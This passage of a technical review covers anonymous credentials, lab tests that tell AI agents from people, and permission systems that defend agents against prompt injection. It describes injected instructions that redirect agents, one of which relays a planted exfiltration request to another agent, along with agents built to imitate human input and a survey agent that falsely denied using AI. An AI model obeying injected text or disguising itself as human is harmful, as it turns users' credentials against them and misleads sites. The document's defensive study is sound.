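All these limits fail if a client can collect unlimited credentials. In 2002 the computer scientist John Douceur showed that, under realistic conditions, a network with no central authority to verify identities can't stop one participant from posing as many. A rate limit therefore has to be tied to something scarce. Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, are tied to Apple hardware. Mozilla (2026) objects that spreading this approach would make web access depend on expensive devices from a few manufacturers, and proposes using things people already have, such as a subscription, a phone number or an old account.

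That is the idea behind Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which Cloudflare announced in June 2026 with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. PACT was not yet live at the end of July (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*). A business that knows its users, such as a VPN provider, acts as an "anchor" and gives each user a few endorsements. When a user visits a new site, the browser swaps an endorsement for a credential with a hidden, adjustable state. The site learns that one of the anchors it trusts vouched for the visitor, but not which one.

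In theory, this design has all three properties, because any business can become an anchor, visitors stay anonymous, and those who behave badly lose access. Cloudflare doesn't treat the trilemma as unavoidable either, since in the same post it calls decentralization mandatory and hopes for a system that is private, open and accountable.

The three still conflict to some degree. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), a technical draft of the design, gives a formula for the abuse a site could face. If an abusive client can make *X* requests per endorsement before a site cuts it off, a client with *E* endorsements can make *X* × *E* requests in all. At 50 requests each, two endorsements allow 100 requests and 40 allow 2,000. Every anchor a site accepts lets in more honest visitors but may also raise *E*.

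Anonymity also limits what a site can do. It can't give visitors from a strict anchor a larger starting allowance, because that would reveal which anchor vouched for them. Mozilla concludes that the starting allowance has to suit the weakest anchor on the list. A site also can't see directly which anchor's users cause trouble. Mozilla suggests combining encrypted reports into a score for each anchor, but in the July draft that section was still a to-do note. The design holds abusers accountable only by cutting off their access, so a shop that paid out on a false claim would still not know whom to pursue.

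Under this scheme, an AI agent can carry its user's credential. This arrangement is actor-neutral because the site can't tell from the credential alone whether the user or the agent is acting, and the user loses standing if the agent misbehaves. Alternatively, agents can have their own anchors, so that sites can distinguish them from people and treat them differently if they want to. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a related system for admitting and limiting bots without tying a request to a particular sender.

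### Five hundred accounts

A concert venue lets each account buy 4 tickets. A reseller opens 500 free accounts and buys 2,000 tickets without any account exceeding the limit. The venue wanted to limit how many tickets each person could buy, but its rule applies only to accounts.

Charging for accounts helps only if the price is high enough. If a reseller makes $50 on each ticket, an account is worth $200, so paying a dollar or two for a phone number to register it is no obstacle. A fee high enough to deter the reseller would also keep out most fans. Any per-person rule has the same weakness, including arXiv's cap on papers per submitter. The US Federal Communications Commission's 2017 consultation on net neutrality had the problem on a larger scale, drawing nearly 18 million bot-generated comments by a count cited in *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024).

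PACT-style endorsements make extra identities harder to get, which is enough for some purposes. A newspaper loses little if a reader with three endorsements gets nine free articles instead of three. But these endorsements aren't enough for an election, because the same person could vote three times.

The venue wants its tickets to reach many different people, and an AI agent that buys four for one fan doesn't interfere with that. The venue therefore has to count principals, but it doesn't need a human to press the button. Similarly, software can transmit a ballot as long as one eligible person made the choice.

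Rules on informed consent and human approval are stricter because they require a particular person to take part in a particular act. A patient who hasn't understood an operation hasn't consented to it, no matter how the hospital got the form. A company that requires a manager to approve an agent's large payments wants a second judgement, which it doesn't get if the agent can approve them itself.

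### One credential per person

Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials as a way to count people without naming them. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and neither the issuer nor the services that accept it can trace its use across services, even if they pool their records.

To enrol, a person shows the issuer evidence with some offline basis, such as a passport or a tax number, and the issuer checks that it hasn't given them a credential before. Later, when the ticket site asks for proof, the person's phone shows that it holds a valid credential and supplies a pseudonym for that site. One common method calculates the pseudonym from a secret in the credential and the site's name. The same person therefore always gets the same pseudonym at the ticket site and an unrelated one everywhere else, so the site can detect a second sign-up without learning who is making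 it. Adler and colleagues think AI can't pass for a person offline or break modern cryptography, and the scheme relies on both limits.

If the venue accepted credentials from only one issuer, the reseller would need 500 people for the 500 accounts. Adler and colleagues argue for several issuers, so that no single institution decides who counts as a person. But one person can then hold a credential from each issuer. If the venue accepts five issuers, one person can buy 20 tickets, and the reseller needs only 100 people. That may be acceptable for concerts, but it isn't for a vote. The vote's organizers would need either a single issuer or issuers that compare their lists, and either choice gives up some of the protection that several issuers were meant to provide.

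Versions of the idea already exist. British Columbia has a Person Credential, and World, formerly Worldcoin, issues credentials to people who let a device scan their irises. Adler and colleagues note that some governments restricted Worldcoin's data collection, saying it broke local law, and that some of them later lifted the restrictions.

A personhood credential shows that a person enrolled, but not that a person is acting now. Someone can use one to verify a dating profile and then let an AI write the messages. Adler and colleagues accept that a dating service that forbids this would have to look for signs of automation, such as activity at all hours of the day. A service therefore still needs bot detection to enforce a rule that depends on whether the actor is human.

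For other rules, an agent can carry the proof for its principal. Adler and colleagues imagine a marketplace where AI assistants post listings and haggle, and some claim to represent users who don't exist. With a personhood credential, an assistant could show that a real person stands behind it. If the assistant caused harm and the person did nothing, the marketplace could suspend that person's right to send assistants. The credential could also reveal when one buyer is sending absurdly low offers through different agents to make a seller doubt the item's value. It wouldn't reveal the buyer's name, so a seller who wanted to sue would need another way to identify the buyer.

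### What a touch on a security key proves

When a rule requires someone to take part at that moment, the usual tool is WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys and security keys. The website sends a random challenge. The browser adds the site's address, and the authenticator (a security key, phone or laptop) signs both, along with some yes-or-no flags. The "user presence" flag means someone interacted with the device, usually by touching it. The "user verification" flag means the device also checked a PIN, a fingerprint or a face. The website receives only the result of that check.

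User presence doesn't establish who touched the device. User verification limits this to people who can unlock it, but a couple who share a PIN will both pass. Software can also imitate an authenticator and set both flags itself, so a site that wants to rule this out has to accept only approved hardware.

Even when the right person touches the sensor, they may not mean to approve the action. Suppose the shop asks for confirmation before it sends an $800 refund to a new card. The agent reaches that step in the customer's browser, and the customer's phone shows its ordinary sign-in prompt. The customer assumes the shop has logged them out and touches the sensor. The signature is valid, and the shop has linked it to the refund in its own records, but the customer never saw the amount.

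Secure Payment Confirmation, a related web specification, deals with part of this problem. The browser displays the payee and the amount, and the authenticator signs those details along with the challenge. The resulting record is about as good as AP2's mark that the customer was present for a purchase. It establishes what was on the screen, but the customer may not have read it, or may have touched the sensor under threat. No flag records whether the person understood the choice and was free to refuse, as informed consent requires.

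Services can still make a considered decision more likely. The shop can write the confirmation message itself from the transaction details, since a summary written by the agent may repeat the agent's mistake. It can send the message to a device that the agent doesn't control, and it can ask rarely so that customers keep reading the requests. The presence check then shows that somebody responded.

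### Exclusion, surveillance, sale and gatekeeping

Some people have nobody to vouch for them. Adler and colleagues report that about 850 million people lack official identification and 3.3 billion lack an official digital identity for online transactions. They say services can keep the credentials optional for basic functions and issuers can accept other kinds of evidence, which might even admit people whom current identity checks exclude. Useful software can be left out too. A critique of PACT on the blog rud.is (2026) lists archives, feed readers and researchers who scan the internet for security flaws, none of which has an account with a likely anchor. Mozilla answers that a visitor without an endorsement could complete a CAPTCHA or log in, as visitors do now.

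The blog's author doubts that the fallback would stay tolerable. As more visitors carry tokens, each site has more reason to suspect those who don't, until an optional token becomes a requirement that nobody decided on. Adler and colleagues describe much the same mechanism as a benefit. If agents with trustworthy principals can easily prove that those principals are trustworthy, agents that offer no proof will seem to have something to hide. That inference is fair only if every honest party can get the proof, and judging by the figures on identification, many can't.

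The cryptography is a strong answer to concerns about surveillance, but it protects only the credential. Sites can still recognize visitors by their internet addresses, cookies or timing. Schlesinger and colleagues point out that a site that accepts only one anchor also learns where each visitor's endorsement came from. Enrolment is another risk because an issuer may hold passports or iris data. A dishonest site could also ask for a photo of an identity card by claiming that a credential needs renewing. Adler and colleagues want issuers to store as little as possible and submit to audits. They concede that people who merely fear being traced may speak less freely.

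No design stops people from selling or lending their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them over to bots, unless services limit how often each credential can be used. They also propose expiry dates and regular re-authentication. These measures raise the reseller's costs, though perhaps not by enough. If 500 people each rent out a credential for $20, the reseller pays $10,000 for access to 2,000 tickets, or $5 a ticket, and still makes $45 on each. Credential sellers may be deterred more by the risk that being caught once could lose them their own access to the venue for years. According to the rud.is critique, the obvious next defence, tying tokens to approved hardware, would bring back the manufacturer control that PACT is supposed to avoid.

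The PACT announcement left open who may issue credentials, a question rud.is calls "the whole ballgame". PACT's designers reply that any site can become an anchor and every site chooses which anchors to trust. Schlesinger and colleagues admit that services that manage limits for many sites will still gain from size, because they see more of each client's behaviour. Cloudflare's test for the whole project is whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device and browser and still reach the web. It says "we should stop" if only approved hardware will work.

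An open market in anchors is reasonable for newspapers and shops, which can accept a rough limit. It works poorly for a vote, because counting people exactly requires an issuer that can recognize everybody it has already enrolled. Few institutions besides governments can do that for a whole population, and a hostile government could withhold the credential from its critics.

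## Laboratory tests of telling AI agents from people

Rules that admit only humans, or that make software identify itself, depend on bot detection even where visitors hold personhood credentials. The two main approaches researchers have tested are giving visitors a puzzle and recording how they move, type and scroll. Laboratory tests have an advantage over tests on a live website because the experimenter knows whether each visitor is a human or an AI agent.

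### Puzzles

In May 2025, CAPTCHAs still separated people from AI models fairly well. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested people and agents built on nine models on 20 types of interactive puzzle. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles, and the best agent solved 40.0%.

A year later, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on ten types of puzzle, including sliders, jigsaws and icons to click in order. On uncluttered pages, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.0% of the puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70.0%, while the weakest model solved 9.4%. Four models transcribed distorted text, the original form of CAPTCHA, without a mistake. On harder versions of five of the puzzle types, the best score fell to 62.0%.

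Song and colleagues also tried a stricter rule on eight puzzle families, counting an answer only if the recorded clicks and drags matched the intended way of solving the puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 45.0%. A site that also checks how visitors solve a puzzle could therefore stop many agents that get the answer right. It would first need to know how many people fail the check too.

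Newer models have since replaced those. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) consider the older kinds of puzzle largely solved, so for *TuringSpace* they built 125 spatial reasoning tasks that are completed by clicking and dragging. People solved 94.1% of them, in 33 seconds on average. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 57.9%.

That gap depends partly on how much computing the agent's owner will pay for. The main test ran the leading models at medium reasoning effort. When Ding and colleagues repeated one version of each task at every effort level, GPT-6 Astra reached 83.2% at the highest, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.6% at the lowest to 74.4%. They also told every model that it had permission to solve CAPTCHAs, but Gemini 4 Argon still refused in a few attempts. The scores measure what a model can do, but an ordinary consumer agent might decline to try.

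Training can also narrow the gap between agents and people. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used 4,000 test puzzles of 20 types. People scored 94.1%, and three commercial models scored between 49.4% and 69.2%. A small open model scored 11.4% before training on puzzles of the same types and 71.7% afterwards. A new type of puzzle may therefore hold agents back only until somebody collects enough examples to train a model on.

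Success rates for single puzzles can make a CAPTCHA look stronger than it is, because a live site often offers another puzzle after a failure. A solver that gets half of the puzzles right would pass 94% of the time given four tries (1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375). *Robot Visions* (2026) reports an automated solver that got through 92.6% of 500 live sessions with Google's reCAPTCHA, although it solved only 58.0% of one kind of image challenge and 43.5% of the other.

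### Seven agents and 56 students

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) studied AI agents doing everyday online tasks. They built a website for booking a flight, shopping, and reading and posting in a forum. Seven agents each completed 1,000 runs, split among the three tasks. Five were commercial products (OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus) and two were open source (Browser Use and Skyvern). For comparison, 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, producing 546 recorded sessions.

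The website collected browser fingerprints and behavioural fingerprints. A browser fingerprint is a set of technical details that a browser reveals, such as screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. A behavioural fingerprint describes how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions to identify each visitor as human or as a specific agent, then tested it on the rest.

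They scored the classifier with F1, which combines precision and recall. For a given label, precision (*P*) is the share of sessions given that label that were labeled correctly, and recall (*R*) is the share of sessions that should have the label that received it. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so a perfect classifier scores 1. In a second experiment, they trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third.

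| Evidence used | All tasks in training | Forum new | Shopping new | Flights new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | 0.82 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Browser fingerprints did poorly because several agents shared the same one. On one Mac, Atlas, Browser Use and Claude had identical fingerprints, so the classifier labelled them all Atlas. The agents were easy to tell apart by behaviour. Their pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while the students' travelled across the screen. Some agents pasted text in one go, and others typed with a few milliseconds between keys, faster than any student could.

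Behaviour was much less reliable on a task the classifier hadn't seen. Some of the errors confused one agent with another, so the lower scores don't measure how many people a website would mistake for agents. Adding browser fingerprints restored most of the accuracy, but that may be partly because the locally run agents used the same few computers in training and testing, while the students used other computers. An agent working in a customer's own browser, like the one returning the coat, would tend to show the customer's fingerprint. Wang and colleagues warn against assuming that people and agents never share fingerprints in practice.

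The classifier needed about three minutes of behaviour to reach its best score, or about one minute when it used both kinds of evidence. The agents usually finished a whole task within three minutes, so a shop that relied on behaviour alone might not confidently identify an agent until after the agent had pressed the refund button.

Wang and colleagues then compared their classifier with Cloudflare's free bot controls. They turned on both settings aimed at AI bots and had each agent attempt the three tasks. The classifier recognized all seven agents, but Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six finished the tasks. Manus appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so the block probably relied on Manus identifying itself.

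The comparison favours the classifier, which was trained on thousands of sessions from those same seven agents. It also covers only Cloudflare's free product, so it doesn't measure what the company's paid detectors can do. Still, the result shows that a small website with the free controls switched on can't assume it is keeping agents out. Many agents run in an ordinary browser on the user's own network, so a list of known crawlers won't catch them.

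### Adding a third label

Most bot detectors classify activity as either human or bot. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Technical University of Munich, examined how such detectors classify AI agents. The researchers trained four detectors on recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs and on simulated bots. They then tested the detectors on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser through Playwright, a widely used browser-control program.

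Three of the four classifiers let many agents through as human. A simple neural network passed 39.1% of them, a transformer (the type of network behind language models) passed 34.5%, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, passed 30.0%. The fourth, XGBoost, which also uses decision trees, passed none.

When Choudhary and colleagues added a third label for agents and trained three types of model on examples of humans, bots and agents, the detectors caught every agent in all 30 runs. The researchers conclude that two labels can't represent a web with three kinds of visitor, but most of the improvement probably came from the examples of agents rather than the third label. XGBoost caught every agent with two labels, and the researchers acknowledge that a two-label detector trained with agents among its bots would classify them as bots. The third label is still useful,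 for instance to a site that wants to block bots but admit agents under limits.

The team also had agents imitate people. The simplest imitation added curved mouse paths and human-like pauses, and the most thorough replayed mouse movements recorded from real people. The three-label detectors still caught all 2,299 test sessions, including those with imitators.

The team could tell the agents from people because of Playwright, the software that carried out the agents' clicks. A physical mouse sends a continual stream of small movement signals, and a scroll wheel sends its own. Playwright produces clicks and scrolls by command, without those streams, and copying a person's mouse path doesn't add them. The team could catch every agent by measuring only how often movement signals arrived and how much the length of clicks varied. It had also designed four measurements to capture the pauses while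 a language model works out its next step, but it could drop all four without missing an agent.

So the detector recognizes a particular way of operating a browser, whether or not an AI is behind it. It might well flag a person's script that involves no AI. Choudhary and colleagues expect it to miss an AI agent whose input reaches the browser another way, such as through the operating system. They tested only one AI model and one control program.

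The people solved CAPTCHAs with a mouse, while the agents filled in forms, logged in and read pages, so the detectors may have been picking up the difference in tasks. Choudhary and colleagues removed every measurement tied to the type of task, and the detectors still caught all the agents. But the human recordings came from a public dataset and the agent recordings from the team itself, so differences in how the two recorded events could have made the agents easier to detect. A test with people and agents doing the same tasks on the same equipment would settle this.

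### Agents built to pass as people

Detection looks less promising on phones. Zhu, Zheng and Yu (2026), in *Turing Test on Screen*, collected data on how people touch and swipe, and found that unmodified agents were easy to detect from their unnatural movements. They then built agents that imitate human movement, which were much harder to distinguish from people and did their tasks about as well as the unmodified ones.

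This is compatible with the Munich result. The Munich detectors relied on signals that the control software failed to produce and that better movements couldn't supply, whereas Zhu and colleagues concentrated on the movements themselves, which an agent can improve. They also designed both the imitation and the measures of its success, so their finding needs to be tested by someone who built only the detector.

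Each of these experiments compared detectors and agents at a single point in time. Wang and colleagues saw ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint change during their study, probably because OpenAI had updated the product. They expect detection to become an arms race. A developer with money at stake could watch which sessions get blocked, adjust the agent and try again, and the website would then have to retrain its detector. None of the experiments tested several rounds of this, so they don't show how long a detector stays accurate or how much it costs to keep it up to date.

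### When most visitors are people

Choudhary and colleagues found one measurement that, used alone, identified every agent, but only because the detector had learned to label everything an agent. Their test had equal numbers of people, bots and agents, so a third of the detector's flags were correct. On a website where agents account for 2% of sessions, only 2% of its flags would be correct.

When agents are rare, humans can make up a large share of the sessions that even a good detector flags. Suppose a site has 1,000,000 sessions, of which 2%, or 20,000, are agents. A detector that catches 95% of agents flags 19,000 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 980,000 human sessions, that adds 9,800 false alarms, so only 66% of its 28,800 flags are correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% raises that share to 95%, although the detector catches no more agents than before.

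| | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Agents correctly flagged | 19,000 | 19,000 |
| Agents missed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People wrongly flagged | 9,800 | 980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 66% | 95% |

If agents make up a share *p* of sessions and the detector catches a share *d* of them with a false alarm rate *f*, the share of flags that are correct is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). This share depends heavily on *p*, so a newspaper and a payroll service could get very different results from the same detector. If agents account for only 0.2% of one million sessions, a detector that catches 95% of agents with a 1% false alarm rate correctly flags 1,900 agents and wrongly flags 9,980 people, so 16% of its flags are correct.

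These rates are invented for the example, and laboratory tests are usually too small to supply real ones. The test set in Wang and colleagues' main experiment would have included about 110 of the students' sessions, and the classifier labelled them all correctly when it used both kinds of evidence. With no errors in 110 sessions, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.7%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the site in the example would wrongly flag more than 26,000 sessions. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 human sessions without an error, and more if the same people supplied several sessions each.

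In the Munich study, the three-label transformer mistook about 1.5% of people for bots, and the other two types of model about 0.7%. None of them mistook a person for an agent, but a site that blocks both bots and agents would still block the people mistaken for bots. At those rates, the site in the example would turn away roughly 7,000 to 15,000 human sessions. Choudhary and colleagues designed some of their simulated bots to resemble people, so the rates could be higher or lower with real bots.

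### Who gets the false alarms

A false alarm rate of 1% could mean that everyone is wrongly flagged on one visit in a hundred, or that one person in a hundred is wrongly flagged on every visit. The second is a danger for detectors that rely on behaviour, because people bring the same habits and equipment each time.

Some disabled people use a computer in ways that resemble the agents in these experiments. A blind person with a screen reader usually navigates pages by keyboard, so the pointer may never move. Dictation software can enter a whole phrase at once, much as some agents paste text. Voice-control software may make the pointer jump straight to a button. The Munich recordings contain only people using a mouse, and 56 students are too few to measure errors for any small group. A website therefore can't use either study to estimate how often it would lock these users out.

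Harder puzzles also stop some people. *GestaltBench* (2026) describes a prototype CAPTCHA that asks visitors to find a shape they can see only by combining many small cues. Seven people recognized the shape 66.07% of the time, and three AI models 20.83%, so the people still failed about a third of the time. On one family of puzzles, two of the models solved every challenge and did better than the people.

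The higher human scores in the other tests come from experienced participants. Three co-authors on Ding and colleagues' paper supplied the 94.1% for *TuringSpace*, though they hadn't built or reviewed the tasks. Two annotators supplied the human score for *CaptchaArena*, and they solved only 65.5% of the puzzles in one of its 20 types. A person who can't see the picture can't solve any of these puzzles, and someone with a tremor may struggle to drag a piece into place. A site can offer an alternative, such as a spoken puzzle, but agents can choose it too.

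Judging visitors by internet address can penalize people for what someone else on their network does. A university, library or mobile phone company may put thousands of people behind one address. If one student's agent sends a flood of requests, a site may start challenging everyone on campus. The method also does little against an agent in someone's home, because its requests come from the same address as the rest of the household's.

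The harm from a false alarm depends on what the site does with the flag. If a flagged customer has to confirm an $800 refund, 9,800 false alarms mean 9,800 extra confirmations. If the site refuses the refund or closes the account, some of those customers lose money they are owed and may have no way to prove that they are human.

### Sessions without a right answer

Wang and colleagues could mark each answer right or wrong because they had assigned each session to a person or a program. None of these experiments included the mixed sessions that Lee and Elmore reported seeing in Cloudflare's data.

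Judging each action separately would help if a customer chose a coat and then let an agent pay for it. It would help less if an agent filled in a refund form with a false reason for the return, and the customer checked the form and submitted it. A detector could correctly attribute the typing to software and the click to a person, but the shop still wouldn't know whether the customer had noticed the false reason.

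The experiments also couldn't test Loosemore's point that detection doesn't reliably show whether the customer authorized the action, because all seven of Wang and colleagues' agents were following the researchers' instructions. A hijacked agent would move its pointer in the same jumps.

### Where detection is worth using

Detection works well on known agents that don't try to hide. Wang and colleagues' classifier could usually identify which of the seven products was in use, which most login systems can't do. A shop that noticed a run of false damage claims could use this to find out whether they came from one company's agent and ask the company to fix it. The shop would be examining hundreds of sessions together, so a few wrong labels wouldn't change the conclusion, and no customer would lose a refund because of one.

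A detector can also reduce abuse without catching all of it. If a ticket site stops 60% of a reseller's agents, the reseller has to run two and a half times as many to buy the same number of tickets. The site could send flagged buyers to a slower queue, which would inconvenience people it had flagged by mistake but still let them buy. Partial detection works only while running more agents costs the reseller money.

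Detection makes the most sense where a service needs a human and can tolerate mistakes. Online surveys are an example, because researchers want to know what people think and even an AI's honest answers are useless to them. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes tests of three browser agents on such surveys. In the simplest version, Perplexity's agent completed all ten attempts, Claude's completed five and Gemini's completed none. Across the experiment, Gemini's agent refused all 90 times because the consent form said that the survey needed genuine human answers.

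Asking about AI use in the survey was surprisingly effective, though not reliable. Claude's agent correctly identified itself 33 times, identified itself as ChatGPT once, and once answered that it had not used AI. Perplexity's agent also identified itself as ChatGPT once. An agent built to deceive would presumably answer falsely every time, so asking mainly catches agents whose developers haven't tried to hide them. Researchers can also check for the agents' distinctive input patterns. They can discard a doubtful answer and recruit someone else, but they should still pay an honest participant flagged by mistake.

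## Laboratory tests of limiting agents by permission

Restricting what an agent can do should protect a shop and its customers even when nobody can tell that an agent is acting. Researchers have tested this mostly against prompt injection, in which hostile text redirects an agent. Suppose a customer's agent opens a web page about returns, where a stranger has hidden an instruction for agents to change the account's delivery address. An agent that obeys is a confused deputy, because it uses the customer's valid credential against the customer.

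*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* sorts the defences into four families: deriving rules for a task, tying them to an identified agent, checking each action, and tracking where data comes from and goes. Many agents start without most of these defences. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited agent frameworks and found that they control which tools an agent has but, by default, don't authorize each call. Published experiments with the systems MiniScope, Progent, CaMeL and PAuth show what such checks can add.

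### Finding the smallest set of scopes

An assistant connected to Gmail or Slack holds OAuth scopes, each of which permits a group of operations. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds the smallest set of scopes a task needs. The agent submits a list of the operations it plans to use, and a solver picks the scopes. The system then asks the user to approve any new ones for one use, for the session or permanently. A checker intercepts every call and adds the user's real credentials only if the approved scopes allow the call.

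The solver minimizes the sum of cost(*v*) × *x*ᵥ over all scopes *v*, where cost(*v*) is the number of operations *v* permits and *x*ᵥ is 1 if *v* is selected and 0 otherwise. At least one selected scope must permit each planned operation. Picking the narrowest scope for each operation separately can give a higher total. Suppose the planned operations are A and B. One scope permits A and two other operations, a second permits B and two others, and a third permits A, B and two others. The separate choices give a total of 3 + 3 = 6, while the third scope alone gives 4.

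Zhu, Tseng and colleagues compared the solver with five language models on synthetic requests for ten real applications. Each model received the plan and a list of which scopes permit which operations. The three commercial models matched the solver 70–83% of the time, and the two open models matched it 20–34% of the time. For tasks that spanned several applications, GPT-5's choices permitted 1.12 times as many operations as the solver's, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's permitted 1.47 times as many.

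Newer models may do better, but asking them to be more cautious probably won't be enough. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models both left out permissions the task needed and granted sensitive ones it didn't.

Companies also choose scopes that are too broad. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues found six examples among the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only read features but requested scopes that also allowed it to change and delete mail. Those scopes covered 50 operations, when 32 would have been enough.

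The solver adds little delay. For tasks across several applications, it raised the average time from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds, compared with 20.50 seconds when GPT-5 chose the scopes. But the experiments didn't measure how many attacks the system stops, and it isn't designed to stop attacks within an approved scope, so an agent with a general refund scope could still send a refund to a stranger's card.

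The smallest set for a plan may also be larger than the task requires. For example, an agent might plan to search the customer's whole inbox for a receipt, so the solver would include permission to read it, although the order page already shows the purchase. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that there may not be a single smallest set. If one scope exposes private messages and another allows changes to a calendar, counting operations doesn't establish which the user would rather grant.

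### Rules that can't widen unnoticed

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts which tools an agent can call and the details of each call. A language model reads the user's task and drafts rules, for example that the agent may request a refund only for order 48213 and only to the original card. A non-AI checker then blocks any call that doesn't match a rule.

The model can propose new rules as the agent gathers more information. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), meaning that it allows nothing new. A solver checks this condition, and a policy that fails it needs approval. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The need to post on Slack becomes clear only after the agent reads the email, so the first rules have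 to be expanded. A hostile email can lead to a request for more permissions in the same way, and the solver can't distinguish that request from a legitimate one.

The main tests used GPT-4o as the agent and to write the rules. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks with planted attacks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as without it. When the agent was a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it.

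In these tests, the system automatically approved every request for wider rules, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% figure therefore doesn't test the guarantee that rules never widen without real approval. It depended partly on the rule-writing model not proposing what the attacker wanted. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the risk that hostile tool results could lead the update step to relax the limits. When Shi and colleagues had a security-conscious reviewer check the rules, no attack succeeded. Their attacks aimed at the update step raised the success rate only slightly.

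The experiment also compared Progent with three detectors that scan text for injected instructions. The detectors missed attacks and flagged harmless text at high rates, though some had done well on data similar to their training examples. A rule that specifies the right destination card works however the attacker words the instruction.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) keeps hostile text away from the model that decides what to do. According to Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, a planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program that sets out every step. A second model reads emails and web pages but can't call tools. Software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Hidden text can affect which planned branch the program takes, but it can't add a step.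 *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) takes a similar approach with coding agents, capping the task's permissions before the agent reads any untrusted files.

The protection can fail when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of agents to send a summary of job applicants over Slack, after planting an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent followed its plan, but it pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent trusted the whole request and sent the email as well. A customer's agent could cause the same failure in a shop's support agent by passing on text from a web page containing such an instruction.

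Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, so the receiving agent's planner never gets the data. To test it, they divided AgentDojo's tools among specialist agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models.

| Share of attacks that succeeded | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
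| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so this benchmark can't show whether CaMeL makes it safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, because a large public competition found attacks that worked on every frontier model it tested. Even zero successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. The guarantee also depends on the tracking software, which can miss some indirect influences.

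On a separate benchmark of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data and couldn't add a step it later turned out to need.

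### Permissions taken from the task itself

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, have the services that receive the requests work out the permissions. In their system, PAuth, the user signs the text of the task, and each service involved gets a copy. Each service's own language model translates the text into a short program without reading any outside content. Ordinary software then uses the program to determine exactly which calls the service should expect. If a call doesn't match, the service asks the user.

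One test task asked the agent to refund $10.00 that a friend had just sent. The task didn't give the friend's account number, so the bank's rule took it from the bank's signed record of the incoming payment. A payment of $10 to anybody else, or of $11 to the friend, wouldn't match the rule. When an amount comes from another company, such as the total of a shopping cart, that company signs the figure and the bank checks the signature.

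PAuth flagged all 634 calls in which the researchers had changed an amount, a recipient, a tool or a condition. It let 71 of 100 legitimate tasks run without extra approval. The other 29 lacked details, such as which Slack channels a new colleague needed. After the researchers filled these in, all 100 ran. Translating a task cost $0.002 to $0.038 on average, depending on the model, and each service has to do its own translation.

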